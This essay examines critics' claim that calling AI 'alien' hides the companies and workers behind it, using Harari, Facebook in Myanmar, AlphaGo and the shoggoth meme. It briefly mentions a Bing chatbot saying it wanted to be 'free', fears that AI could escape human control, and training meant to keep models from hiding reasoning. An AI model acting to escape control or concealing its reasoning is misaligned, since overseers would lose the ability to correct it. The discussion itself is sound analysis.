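# The criticism that calling AI alien hides the companies and people who make it

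## What calling AI alien means, and what critics object to

Some writers, researchers and company leaders describe artificial intelligence (AI) as an alien mind, a creature or a new species. These alien descriptions present AI as a mind or being fundamentally unlike humans. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls AI "alien intelligence". Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warned in *An Alien Mind* (2026) of "an alien intellect exceeding our own".

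Some critics of calling AI alien work in AI ethics, and others hold the normal technology view, which is that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology under human control. Both groups object that an AI system is a product that companies build from other people's writing and work, and that calling it an alien tends to leave those companies and people out.

The argument is mostly about large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and is hard to judge without knowing how companies make them.

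### How companies make a language model

A language model is trained on a very large amount of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the piece that did come next would have been slightly more probable, and it repeats this step an enormous number of times. (Formally, training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next.) Whatever the model has of grammar or geography builds up in those numbers, without anyone writing rules for either.

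Engineers choose the text and the size of the model, but the largest group of contributors at this stage is the people who wrote the text, and companies paid most of them nothing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and probably the field's best-known critic, writes in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the training data consist largely of scraped web pages and libraries of pirated books.

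A model at this stage only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions. The company therefore trains it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score the model's answers, and software adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. Many of these raters do piecework for low pay, while others are specialists. Bender gives the example of Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI laboratories with doctors, lawyers and physicists as gig workers and was valued at $10 billion by late 2025. Other AI systems now do much of the grading. Pachocki writes that an AI usually scores the model's actions against a "spec" or "constitution", the company's document setting out how the model should behave.

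Models are also trained on tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, usually with written reasoning, and the software strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. People set up the problems and the checks, but nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems. Pachocki explains that researchers at OpenAI try to base rewards only on the outcome, not on the written reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Human influence seems weakest at this stage, so it is a better place to look for reasons to call these systems alien than the prediction of human text.

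People also decide how a model is put to work. An AI agent is a language model that engineers have connected to software tools, such as a web browser, so that it can take many steps without a person approving each one. The company decides whether to release the agent and with what permissions, and a customer or employee sets the task. According to OpenAI's account of its own agents in September, reported by Fortune (2026), people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI had an interest in appearing to be in control, but the figure on interventions is specific enough to be useful.

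### Unlike us, like us, or acting alone

In 2024 the management professor Ethan Mollick advised people to think of AI as "an alien person rather than a human-built machine" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He offered this as an imperfect analogy and denied that current systems have consciousness or emotions. Still, the phrase "alien person" presents AI as both unlike us and like us, and his advice sets aside the fact that humans built AI, which is what critics most want people to mention.

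Calling AI alien is different from calling it autonomous or anthropomorphizing it. A speaker who calls an AI system alien means that it is a mind unlike ours, whether or not it ever does anything unasked. Describing the system as autonomous means treating it as the one that decides, as in "the agent went rogue", and a speaker could say the same of a system with nothing strange about it. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* also separates the two, putting "alien" under what AI is and "autonomous system" under how AI works. Freire, Nahon and colleagues, in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), define anthropomorphism as the attribution of human-like properties, such as emotions and intentions, to things that are not human.

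An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others. Showing that a chatbot has no feelings refutes an anthropomorphic claim, but not the claim that the chatbot is alien. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that an agent lacks full autonomy because its behaviour goes back to a prompt that a human wrote, but the machinery that carries out the prompt could still be strange. The fact that a model learned from human writing counts against calling it alien but, if anything, makes it more tempting to compare the model with humans.

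Much of the earlier literature objects only to treating language models as like us, so someone who calls them alien could agree with it. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), warned against saying that a model "knows", "believes" or "thinks", and *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extends the warning to "hallucination" and "confused".

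Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "alien" in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). A system may have an unfamiliar profile of abilities, which is how they read Pachocki. It may have goals that diverge from what people intended. It may produce ideas that humans were unlikely to reach but can follow once they see them. Or it may use internal distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, which is the meaning the paper focuses on. Its formal argument is that an idealised model's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions to name them. This shows that such distinctions are possible, but the same argument would also apply to other systems, such as the weather. The group acknowledges that whether any trained model uses such a distinction is an empirical question, and they propose a research programme to investigate it.

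### Where the phrase came from

People spoke of "alien intelligence" before chatbots existed. Millière and Buckner, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nickles, trace the language to the use of deep learning in biology and fundamental physics. There it expressed the hope that machines that analysed data and built their own models could achieve what rationalists such as Descartes had dreamed of, a science free from human perspective and bias. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, may have succeeded because it found features too complex for people to understand. The word "alien" did little harm in that setting, since scientists agreed on the test, which was whether a protein had the predicted shape.

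Millière and Buckner argue that there is no such agreed test for language models, and they call the label "alien" an "almost complete dodge". A speaker sees fluent behaviour and declares it intelligent, then sees that the mechanism differs from ours and declares the intelligence alien. But behaviour alone cannot settle whether the model was intelligent to begin with, because it may be repeating its training text, like a student who has memorised the answer key. Two systems can also behave identically while working quite differently inside, so anyone who claims to have found a new kind of intelligence needs to explain how the system works. Millière and Buckner advise against applying the label to language models until someone provides that explanation.

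Millière and Buckner take experiments that alter a model's internal states as evidence that some of its behaviour has deeper causes than regurgitation. The worry about memorised answers has also weakened since 2024. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* notes that a language model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year. The demand for a definition still stands. Pierucci and colleagues partly meet it, but most people who call AI "alien" do not try to define the term.

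In a 2024 column for *Science*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticises "AI-as-mind" metaphors, among them "neural network", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" itself. She wants metaphors that present AI as computation that simulates particular tasks. Neil Selwyn, who studies technology in education, makes a related argument in *AI … Minding Our Language*, published by the National Education Policy Center in Colorado. He argues that the more people presume a program thinks as a human does, the more comfortable they become with giving it human rights and human jobs. His examples include organisations that replace counsellors with chatbots and commentators who take a program's IQ score at face value.

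It is unclear how far this objection applies to calling AI alien. The podcast Many Minds (2026) listed "alien intelligences" among current metaphors when it introduced an interview with Mitchell. That phrase still attributes a mind to AI, so part of the objection applies. But the harm in Selwyn's examples comes from mistaking a program for something human, and the word "alien" might well discourage that mistake.

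### Bender's case against the term "AI"

Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself, arguing that it has never named a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. McCarthy and three co-authors needed one name for a diverse set of problems and wanted some distance from the neighbouring field of cybernetics, so the term was marketing from its first use. Today people apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products and match faces. Selling all of these under one name suggests a single flexible system that does everything, but in Bender's account they are separate systems that engineers built for separate purposes.

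Chatbots are especially important to the argument. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn users' statements back into questions, and was shocked to find people treating their exchanges with it as private conversations. Bender explains this reaction through linguistics. To make sense of any text, readers have to imagine somebody who meant something by it, and they do this automatically, even when a machine produced the words. Companies can then extend this impression of a mind to every other product they call AI. Bender discusses this alongside investment in AI, which totaled $252.3 billion worldwide in 2024.

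The point about separate systems is only partly right. A chess engine and a protein predictor are different programs, but Millière and Buckner describe Gato, a single DeepMind model that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. One language model today can translate, write code and solve olympiad problems. A person could also accept Bender's whole argument, give up the term "AI", and still say that a particular language model works in an alien way. But the argument does undermine generalizing from one strange system to "AI" as a whole.

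### Four claims

Critics often make their case in one breath. It contains four claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

Critics say that calling AI alien mystifies it, making a system seem less explicable than it is by leaving out how it came about and who made it. Amber Sinha, in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), writes that the terms people use for computational systems "actively distort our cognitive understanding". The dispute is over whether knowing how a system was made explains what it can do. Bender finds it "quite suspect" when promoters of language models call their abilities mysterious, and suggests that testers read reasoning into what is only a model of which words follow which. Millière and Buckner disagree. They argue that "next-token prediction" correctly describes the task but doesn't explain the mechanism that performs it, and they call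 confusing the two the Re-description Fallacy. Henry Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), also finds such debunking arguments often too quick. *Six misconceptions about large language models* lists both "glorified autocomplete" and "superhuman reasoners" among phrases that can harden into folk theories. So the charge of mystification is fair when a speaker leaves out what people know about a system, but not when the system is still puzzling with all of that taken into account.

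The claim about hidden labour is easier to test. Olivia Guest, in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026), treats AI as a relationship in which artefacts appear to perform human cognitive labour, and argues that obscuring the human part distorts people's understanding of the technology. Bender cites an estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that data work makes up about 80 per cent of the effort behind a machine-learning product. The estimate dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and may not apply to today's models. The labour clearly exists, but critics still have to show that people lose sight of it because of how others describe AI.

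Critics also argue that calling AI alien shifts blame or legal duty from companies to the machine. Bender draws on four reasons Helen Nissenbaum gave in 1996 for why blame gets lost around software: many people had a hand in it, licences deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people tend to blame the computer. Only the last has much to do with how people describe the machine. Bender's closing example is Albania, whose prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. This shifted responsibility to the machine by giving it a human job title, without calling it alien.

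Critics press the charge of hype hardest. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn that their products could end humanity are telling investors how important those products are. Meghan Houser writes in *The Other AIs* (2026) that awe at AI's power brings in funding. When Sarah Jaffe interviewed Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna in *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, Bender argued that boosters and doomsayers hold "the same position", since both believe that an immensely powerful AI is inevitable and close. These arguments concern what the warnings do for the companies, and a warning that raises money can still be correct.

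The criticisms apply unevenly to Pachocki's essay. It explains training in fairly plain terms, so it mystifies AI less than its title suggests. It hardly mentions the people who wrote the training text and rated the answers, and it refers to human feedback only once, as a research advance. Pachocki leaves responsibility with people, committing OpenAI to hold back further scaling as needed and asking for mandatory safety rules that auditors or governments can enforce. As for hype, Pachocki believes that no laboratory has made its systems safe enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. Such a warning would be unusual in advertising, although Seymour argues that it helps sell AI anyway.

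Researchers who worry that advanced AI could escape human control often reply to the critics that a company's product can still be unlike us and hard to predict. AI is "grown more than designed", as Pachocki puts it, and the people who run the training at OpenAI are sometimes surprised by the results.

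## Harari's "alien intelligence" and Facebook in Myanmar

Harari makes his case for the word "alien" most fully in *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, and in an extract that the Guardian ran as "Never summon a power you can't control". He argues that AI is the first technology able to make decisions and produce ideas by itself. He thinks "artificial" fits less and less well as AI develops, because the word suggests something that depends on human design. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine about the book, he said he calls AI alien because it "thinks, makes decisions and processes information in a fundamentally different way than humans", not because it comes from outer space.

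Harari puts at least as much weight on another claim, that AI is an agent and no longer a tool. He says that people who invent a printing press decide what to print, but once they have invented an AI, it "starts to make the decisions". This is an autonomy description, and it needs its own evidence. He supports it partly with a definition: "If you can anticipate everything they will do, then it is not AI." But many products surprise their makers. A new drug can have side effects that no chemist expected, and nobody concludes that the drug made a decision. So the argument depends on his examples, and the two best known are a move in the board game Go and the Facebook feed in Myanmar.

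### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Experts rarely played that move so far from the edge, because it seemed to give the opponent too much secure territory along the side. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. AlphaGo won the game, and the match four to one.

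In *Nexus*, Harari treats AlphaGo's move as a symbol of the AI revolution. People had played Go for more than two thousand years without exploring that part of the game, and AlphaGo's makers could not fully explain how the program selected the move.

DeepMind's engineers could explain a good deal, though. They first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from strong human players' games to predict a human's next move. They then had the program play against versions of itself and strengthened the choices that led to wins. Another network learned to estimate, from any position, which side would win. During a match, the program searched through possible continuations, using the networks to choose which ones to follow and to evaluate the positions they led to. David Silver, who led the project, said afterwards that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about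 one in ten thousand. Its training on human games counted against the move, but its search and its practice against itself favoured it.

AlphaGo's move is good evidence that a program can find an idea that people had missed. Go players soon studied the move and borrowed from it, so it was alien only in the mild sense that humans were unlikely to think of it but could understand it afterwards. The move is much weaker evidence for autonomy. DeepMind chose the game and the goal of winning, and the rules determined who won, so what surprised people was how AlphaGo pursued a goal it had been given.

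### What Harari says the algorithms did

From August 2017 Myanmar's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Rakhine State, and burned down hundreds of their villages. More than 700,000 people, over 80 per cent of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine, fled to Bangladesh, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). The army had also carried out a crackdown in 2016, after militants attacked border posts. Throughout this period Burmese-language Facebook was full of posts that described the Rohingya as terrorists or invaders, and some called for their deaths.

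Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* reprints the central passage from *Nexus*. Harari contrasts two Buddhist monks. Vithuddha sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims in his monastery and told the rioters outside that they would have to kill him too. Wirathu was a leading voice of hatred against the Rohingya. Harari writes that Facebook's algorithms were "the kingmakers" in the competition for attention between people like these. He argues that they could just as well have promoted sermons or cooking lessons, but instead they "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

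In the Noema interview, Harari explains that companies gave the algorithms the task of increasing user engagement, and the algorithms discovered that the easiest way was to spread hate, fear and greed. "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage," he says, calling the outcome "unexpected and unanticipated". As with move 37, the machine found its own way to reach a goal that people had set.

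In simplified form, such an algorithm takes each post that a user might see and predicts the probability of several responses, such as a comment, a share or an angry reaction. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. The probabilities come from machine learning on users' past behaviour. People at the company choose which responses count and how much weight each one gets.

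No term in that sum stands for hatred or compassion. The software could have put sermons at the top only if users had responded to them more or staff had changed the formula. So "decided" implies a choice the algorithm never really had. The mechanism isn't very alien, either. Harari himself calls these systems "extremely primitive", and anyone who has watched a crowd gather round a fight can understand why they promoted what they did.

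### The inquiries of 2018

The 2018 final report of the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission identified the Tatmadaw, Myanmar's armed forces, as the main perpetrator and called for senior officers to be investigated for genocide. It found that the authorities had "fostered a climate in which hate speech thrives", and it quoted a Facebook post of September 2017 in which the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote of "aliens", meaning the Rohingya, trying to seize local people's land. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) also focuses on the army, analysing its role in spreading hate speech with material from 43 Facebook pages in the second half of 2017.

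The mission was more guarded about Facebook. Time reported that the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had earlier spoken of the "determining role" of social media, but in its final report the mission called the role "significant". It said Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. The mission asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, and it regretted that Facebook could not supply data on hate speech by country.

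The mission seems to contradict Harari by calling Facebook an instrument, which is close to what he would call a tool, but it did so without looking at the algorithms. Chris Sidoti, one of its members, told Amnesty International that the mission had no information at the time about how the algorithms worked, and that he now thinks they increase the companies' direct liability.

Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. Casey Newton's *One easy thing Facebook should do in Myanmar* (2018) noted that the company released it on the evening before the US midterm elections. But in *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, BSR praised the decision to publish without redactions as "an impressive commitment to transparency". BSR did not directly address the algorithms. Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not been "doing enough"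 to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

Harari attacks Facebook's statement in *Nexus*, and his complaint is close to the one critics make about calling AI alien. In the passage that Monday Morning Memo reprints, he accuses the company by pointing to what "Facebook's own algorithms" did. He argues that the statement leaves this out and moves most of the responsibility onto users, as if the company had merely failed to clean up after them.

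### Meta's choices

Amnesty had evidence that the 2018 inquiries lacked. In 2021 the whistle-blower Frances Haugen disclosed a large set of internal documents from Facebook's parent company, now called Meta. These documents make it possible to investigate who chose the goal, who knew about the harm and who could have changed the system.

Meta chose the goal because users who spend longer on the platform see more advertisements. An employee wrote in December 2019 that virality "occurs because we intentionally encourage it for business reasons". The employee also explained that when users comment to say they hate a post, the comment can lead the software to show the post to more people.

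Meta also made a choice in Myanmar that had little to do with machine learning: it paid publishers for clicks and views. Its Instant Articles programme, introduced in 2016, displayed publishers' articles inside Facebook, where an algorithm ranked them. Amnesty International cites research by Victoire Rio, who worked on digital rights in Myanmar, which found that six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there belonged to legitimate media in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Clickbait sites had taken their place, and a successful one could earn thousands of dollars a month, about ten times the average salary. Many of them carried stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques. Rio told Amnesty that some of the people who ran these sites did it as a business and had no political aim.

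Harari's account is weakest on what Facebook knew. The massacres in Myanmar are hard to call unanticipated, because people had warned the company of the danger for years, and some had flown to California to do so. In November 2012 Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a technology NGO in Myanmar, raised hate speech on Facebook with the company's director of global public policy. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off deadly riots in Mandalay. In March 2015 an employee at the company's headquarters asked the visiting academic Matt Schissler whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and Schissler said it could. Two months later David Madden, who ran a technology foundation in Yangon, told staff that Facebook risked becoming what radio had been in Rwanda. He repeated the warning in January 2017, seven months before the main massacres.

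Some of the evidence supports Harari. The activists mostly warned about hateful posts and Meta's failure to remove them. Madden told Amnesty International that they didn't speak of algorithms in those terms, although they did stress how fast dangerous posts went viral. One episode also closely fits Harari's description of an unexpected result. After the Mandalay riots, Meta released "flower speech" stickers, which users could attach to hateful posts as a protest. According to Schissler, the software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, so the protests made it more popular.

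But in 2016 an internal presentation by Meta's own researchers reported that 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups came from the company's recommendation tools, and concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem." The research looked at political groups in Germany, not Myanmar. By the end of that year the company had been warned about both Myanmar and its recommendation software, but it is less clear whether anyone there had connected the two warnings.

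An internal document from March 2020 describes the ranking scores as "ultimately under our control", which suggests that Meta could have changed the system. Its experiments had found that removing predictions of what users would share reduced misinformation and hate by its own measures. Haugen has proposed going further and returning to a chronological feed. Meta could also have hired more moderators. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. A more precise fix would have been difficult, since staff wrote in 2019 that they had no way of demoting harmful posts without demoting many harmless ones. The choice was probably between a broad change that reduced engagement and no change.

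Harari doubts that anyone could switch off AI once it is part of every institution, and asks, "How do you pull the plug on the internet?" In Myanmar in 2014, the authorities did block Facebook, on the third day of the Mandalay riots. Schissler, who had heard nothing from the company while people were dying, then got an immediate response.

Nobody has yet shown how much the ranking added to the violence. Most of the leaked documents date from after 2017. The best figure on Myanmar comes from 2020, when Meta found that its own automatic recommendations had produced more than 70 per cent of the views of a video by Wirathu, whom it had supposedly banned two years earlier. For 2017, Amnesty International relies mainly on witnesses, including an aid worker who remembered that angry reactions got the most engagement and that "nobody who was promoting peace or calm" appeared in the feed.

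Amnesty's conclusion that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses doesn't depend on that number. Amnesty applied the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Their author, John Ruggie, explained that the relevant factors include whether a company enabled or encouraged harm by others, whether it could or should have known, and how good its efforts to limit the harm were. When Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017, the company replied that its investments in response to that year's events "have been significant" and that it could not discuss the earlier period because of litigation. Moderation has remained a problem. About a decade after the hate campaigns, Human Rights Myanmar spent a year monitoring hate speech and identified 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok with hate speech that the law may or must restrict.

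### Can the company still be to blame?

Critics say that calling AI alien presents business decisions as the acts of a machine. Harari's wording in *Nexus* supports this criticism, since he writes that the algorithms "decided" and "committed" problematic acts. In the Noema interview, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives appear mainly as people who did not intend the result. A reader who knew the story only from Harari would learn about a company's careless choice of goal, but not about the nearly five years of warnings or the payments to clickbait sites.

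Making an algorithm the subject of a sentence doesn't by itself hide the people behind it, though. Amnesty does this too when it writes that algorithms "proactively amplified" hateful content, and so did the Meta researchers who said that recommendation systems grow the problem. But Amnesty also traces what the software did back to the people who wanted engagement and their reasons for wanting it. Harari mentions the advertisements too, but he treats the algorithm's behaviour as the surprising part and spends most of his time on it.

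Harari still holds companies responsible. At a UN summit in July 2023, he called for technology executives to face twenty years in jail if they let bots pass as people (Fortune, 2023). Two months later, he compared AI to an alien species that would take away our power to control the world, then said the threat was "coming from California" (Fortune, 2023). He has apparently applied the same thinking to social media. Main Vision's *Blue Birds and a Mastodon Talking*, a blogger's account, paraphrases him as saying that companies should not be liable for what people post but should be "liable for the decisions made by their own algorithms".

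These positions are consistent. If a company releases a system that it can't predict, that seems a reason to hold the company to a stricter standard, just as the owner of a dangerous animal isn't excused because the animal had a mind of its own. A company could still try to use Harari's premise as an excuse, much as Air Canada did when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. So critics are right that calling AI alien can help a company avoid blame, but they are wrong if they think Harari is excusing companies.

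The larger difficulty is Harari's claim that AI has stopped being a tool, because how much a system decides often depends on the people around it. He gives a good example himself when asked about Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. He describes two camps, one holding that officers approve the system's proposals with very little checking, and the other that analysts review every target thoroughly. He is unsure which to believe and suspects that practice varied over the war. The software could be the same in both accounts, which differ in how much checking commanders require.

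### Agüera y Arcas and the fruit-picking robot

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher and Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, rejects the word "alien" for nearly the opposite reason to most critics. Mitchell objects to treating AI as a mind at all, while Agüera y Arcas is happy to call it intelligent. In a talk at Harvard, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he disputed the idea that what computers do is inferior to human intelligence or even separate from it. He said human and machine intelligence had evolved in similar ways, with cooperation as the key to growing complexity.

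In the Guardian he applied this to the fear that robots are invaders who will steal our jobs. He argues that robots grow out of civilisation as hair and nails grow out of a body, so they belong to humanity and are not competing with it. If people see a fruit-picking robot as a rival to the human picker, for example, they stop looking at the farm's owners, who already regarded the picker as disposable. Here he agrees with the critics about where attention should go, even though he works for one of the companies they have in mind.

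His picture suits Myanmar better than Harari's in one way. People wrote the hateful posts, and the ranking software learned from other people's reactions, so almost everything in the feed came from humanity. But Meta chose to launch Instant Articles, and nobody chooses to grow hair or nails. "Humanity" is also too large a group to hold responsible, since it includes the Rohingya as well as Meta's shareholders. When refugee groups in the camps at Cox's Bazar sought $1 million for an education project, they asked Meta, which refused.

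## The shoggoth drawing and the human writing inside language models

The best-known description of AI as alien among people who work on language models is a joke drawing. On 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a rough sketch of two creatures with tentacles and many eyes. One was labelled "GPT-3", after an earlier OpenAI model. The other, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), was the same creature with a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle.

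The creatures are shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's horror novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931. In the story, an ancient alien race called the Old Ones breeds shoggoths as slaves, and the shoggoths eventually rebel. Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* quotes the passages that make the comparison tempting, in which shoggoths follow spoken commands, converse by mimicking their masters' voices, and develop a stubborn will of their own.

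The drawing spread quickly. Elon Musk posted a version in February 2023 that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. When Kevin Roose of the New York Times asked an AI executive in San Francisco that spring about a sticker on his laptop, the executive called it "the most important meme in A.I.", as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023).

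### What the mask meant

The joke is about how little the last stages of training change. GPT-3 got its abilities from predicting text, and OpenAI said that the later training for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took less than 2 per cent as much computing. Roose explained that some researchers saw the politeness as a flimsy mask over a model that was as strange as before. Tetraspace told him that the shoggoth stood for "something that thinks in a way that humans don't understand". It didn't have to be evil or sentient (see the excerpts in O'Toole 2024, *Meme in AI*). Others took it as a warning about rebellion, which is how Lovecraft's story ends.

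The critics' point about human writing dates back to the shoggoth drawing's first appearance. Goujon and Ricci studied 1,271 posts that linked shoggoths with AI for *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, and found that Tetraspace posted the drawing in reply to a thread that called GPT-3 "a mirror". They read the monster as humanity reflected in its own writing, and the mask as something people needed because they couldn't bear the sight. Most people who later saw the drawing on a sticker probably never saw the thread.

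In February 2023 another user made a later version that labelled the parts of the creature with the stages of training: the body was text prediction, a small human face was training on example answers, and the smiley was RLHF. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used this version in a thread about how companies train language models that got nearly 700,000 views. The criticism that the drawing mystifies AI doesn't really fit its use as a labelled diagram, although none of the labels mentions writers or raters.

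A comment on *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the critics better evidence. The commenter, a member of Lightcone, the team that runs the forum, explains that the team calls any language model "shoggoth", as in "I asked shoggoth". The habit reminds them that they are dealing with something alien that they don't understand or trust, whereas "I asked Claude" makes them think of a person. The commenter also mentions that the word lets a speaker leave out which model they used. This is a small case of what critics complain about, because leaving out the product's name also leaves out the company that made it.

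The drawing suggests a single creature under the mask, but even its fans disagree about whether there is one. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued in September 2022 that a model trained only on text prediction simulates many characters, none of which is the model itself. A LessWrong user later asked why there should be a real shoggoth rather than "masks all the way down". The essayist Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something underneath has to do the acting. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Lambert describes three possibilities: later training may hide a stable agent, select one character from many, or build a default character in a system that has no single self.

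When a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive", a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth", according to *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023). But science fiction is full of computers that want to be free and alive. If the chatbot had taken on a character that novelists invented, Roose was glimpsing something quite human.

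### Parrots, markets and library catalogues

By then critics had already compared language models to parrots. In March 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means random. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how likely the words are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper before it came out. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

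Much of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about whose words go into the training data. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by following links that people posted on Reddit. A survey had found that about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men, and about as many were under 30. Bender and her co-authors wanted developers to build only datasets that they could afford to document. That recommendation has aged much better than the comparison to a parrot, which is a poor description of what models can do now that companies also train them on problems with checkable answers.

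Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, accepted in a 2023 essay for the Economist that a language model is a shoggoth. But they argued that markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy are shoggoths too, and that people have lived among them for two centuries.

Farrell (2023) explains the reasoning most clearly in a longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us*. People in a small community could know everyone who mattered to them. A modern economy depends on far more knowledge than any one mind can hold, so people came to rely on systems that condense it. Prices are the classic example, which Farrell takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A firm that makes car batteries only needs to know what lithium costs, not how it is mined. Officials condense people's lives into categories on forms, and pollsters condense their opinions into percentages. These methods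 are useful on a large scale because they discard most of the detail, but they can look monstrous to someone who has lost a job to the market or been put in the wrong official category.

On this account, training a language model does for writing roughly what a market does for economic knowledge. The result is alien in the sense that it is too vast for anyone to take in, but behind the monster is "what we have said and written". Farrell adds that neither markets nor language models are intelligent or make their own choices. They have tendencies that nobody in particular intended, which observers mistake for a will, much as people do when the pointer moves on a Ouija board. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi compares the models to library catalogues.

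*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), the academic version of this argument, appeared in Science in March 2025. Its co-authors include the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. The paper calls the models cultural because, like print or internet search, they give people access to what others have learned, and social because, like markets and bureaucracies, they also reorganise that information. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. People see a character instead because humans have always passed on knowledge through stories, and the paper calls chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit."

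An incident in Texas shows the practical value of this view. In May 2023 a university teacher pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. As Gupta, Atef and colleagues (2024), in *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?*, recount, the chatbot wrongly answered that it had, and several students were unable to graduate at first. The teacher seems to have assumed that he was questioning someone who could remember. Nobody who thought of ChatGPT as a kind of library catalogue would have asked it for a confession. (A teacher who thought of it as a shoggoth might not have trusted the answer either.)

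Farrell and Shalizi also use the comparison to ask who gains and who loses. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026) they describe the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into a few standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good wheat into poor wheat for the whole lot to qualify for a better grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system cheated them. A language model also simplifies what people have produced, and its owners may likewise be able to profit from this at the producers' expense.

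One problem with the account, raised by a commenter on Language Log, is that markets and bureaucracies would vanish if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear would carry on without us. This is a fair objection to the comparison, although it doesn't show that anyone will build such an AI. Another problem has emerged since 2025, when Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and that making them larger wouldn't change this. They allowed that other kinds of AI might one day be agents, but companies have since put language models themselves to work as agents for hours at a time. Farrell and Shalizi can still deny that these systems have intentions, but it has become harder to compare them with a catalogue.

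They raise the third problem themselves. In 2026 they granted that many details of how the models work remain obscure, and that some of the models' internal simplifications may be "orthogonal to any human concept". Pierucci and colleagues treat that possibility as the strongest sense in which a model could be alien. It seems a person can hold the cultural technology view and still think the inside of a model is very strange.

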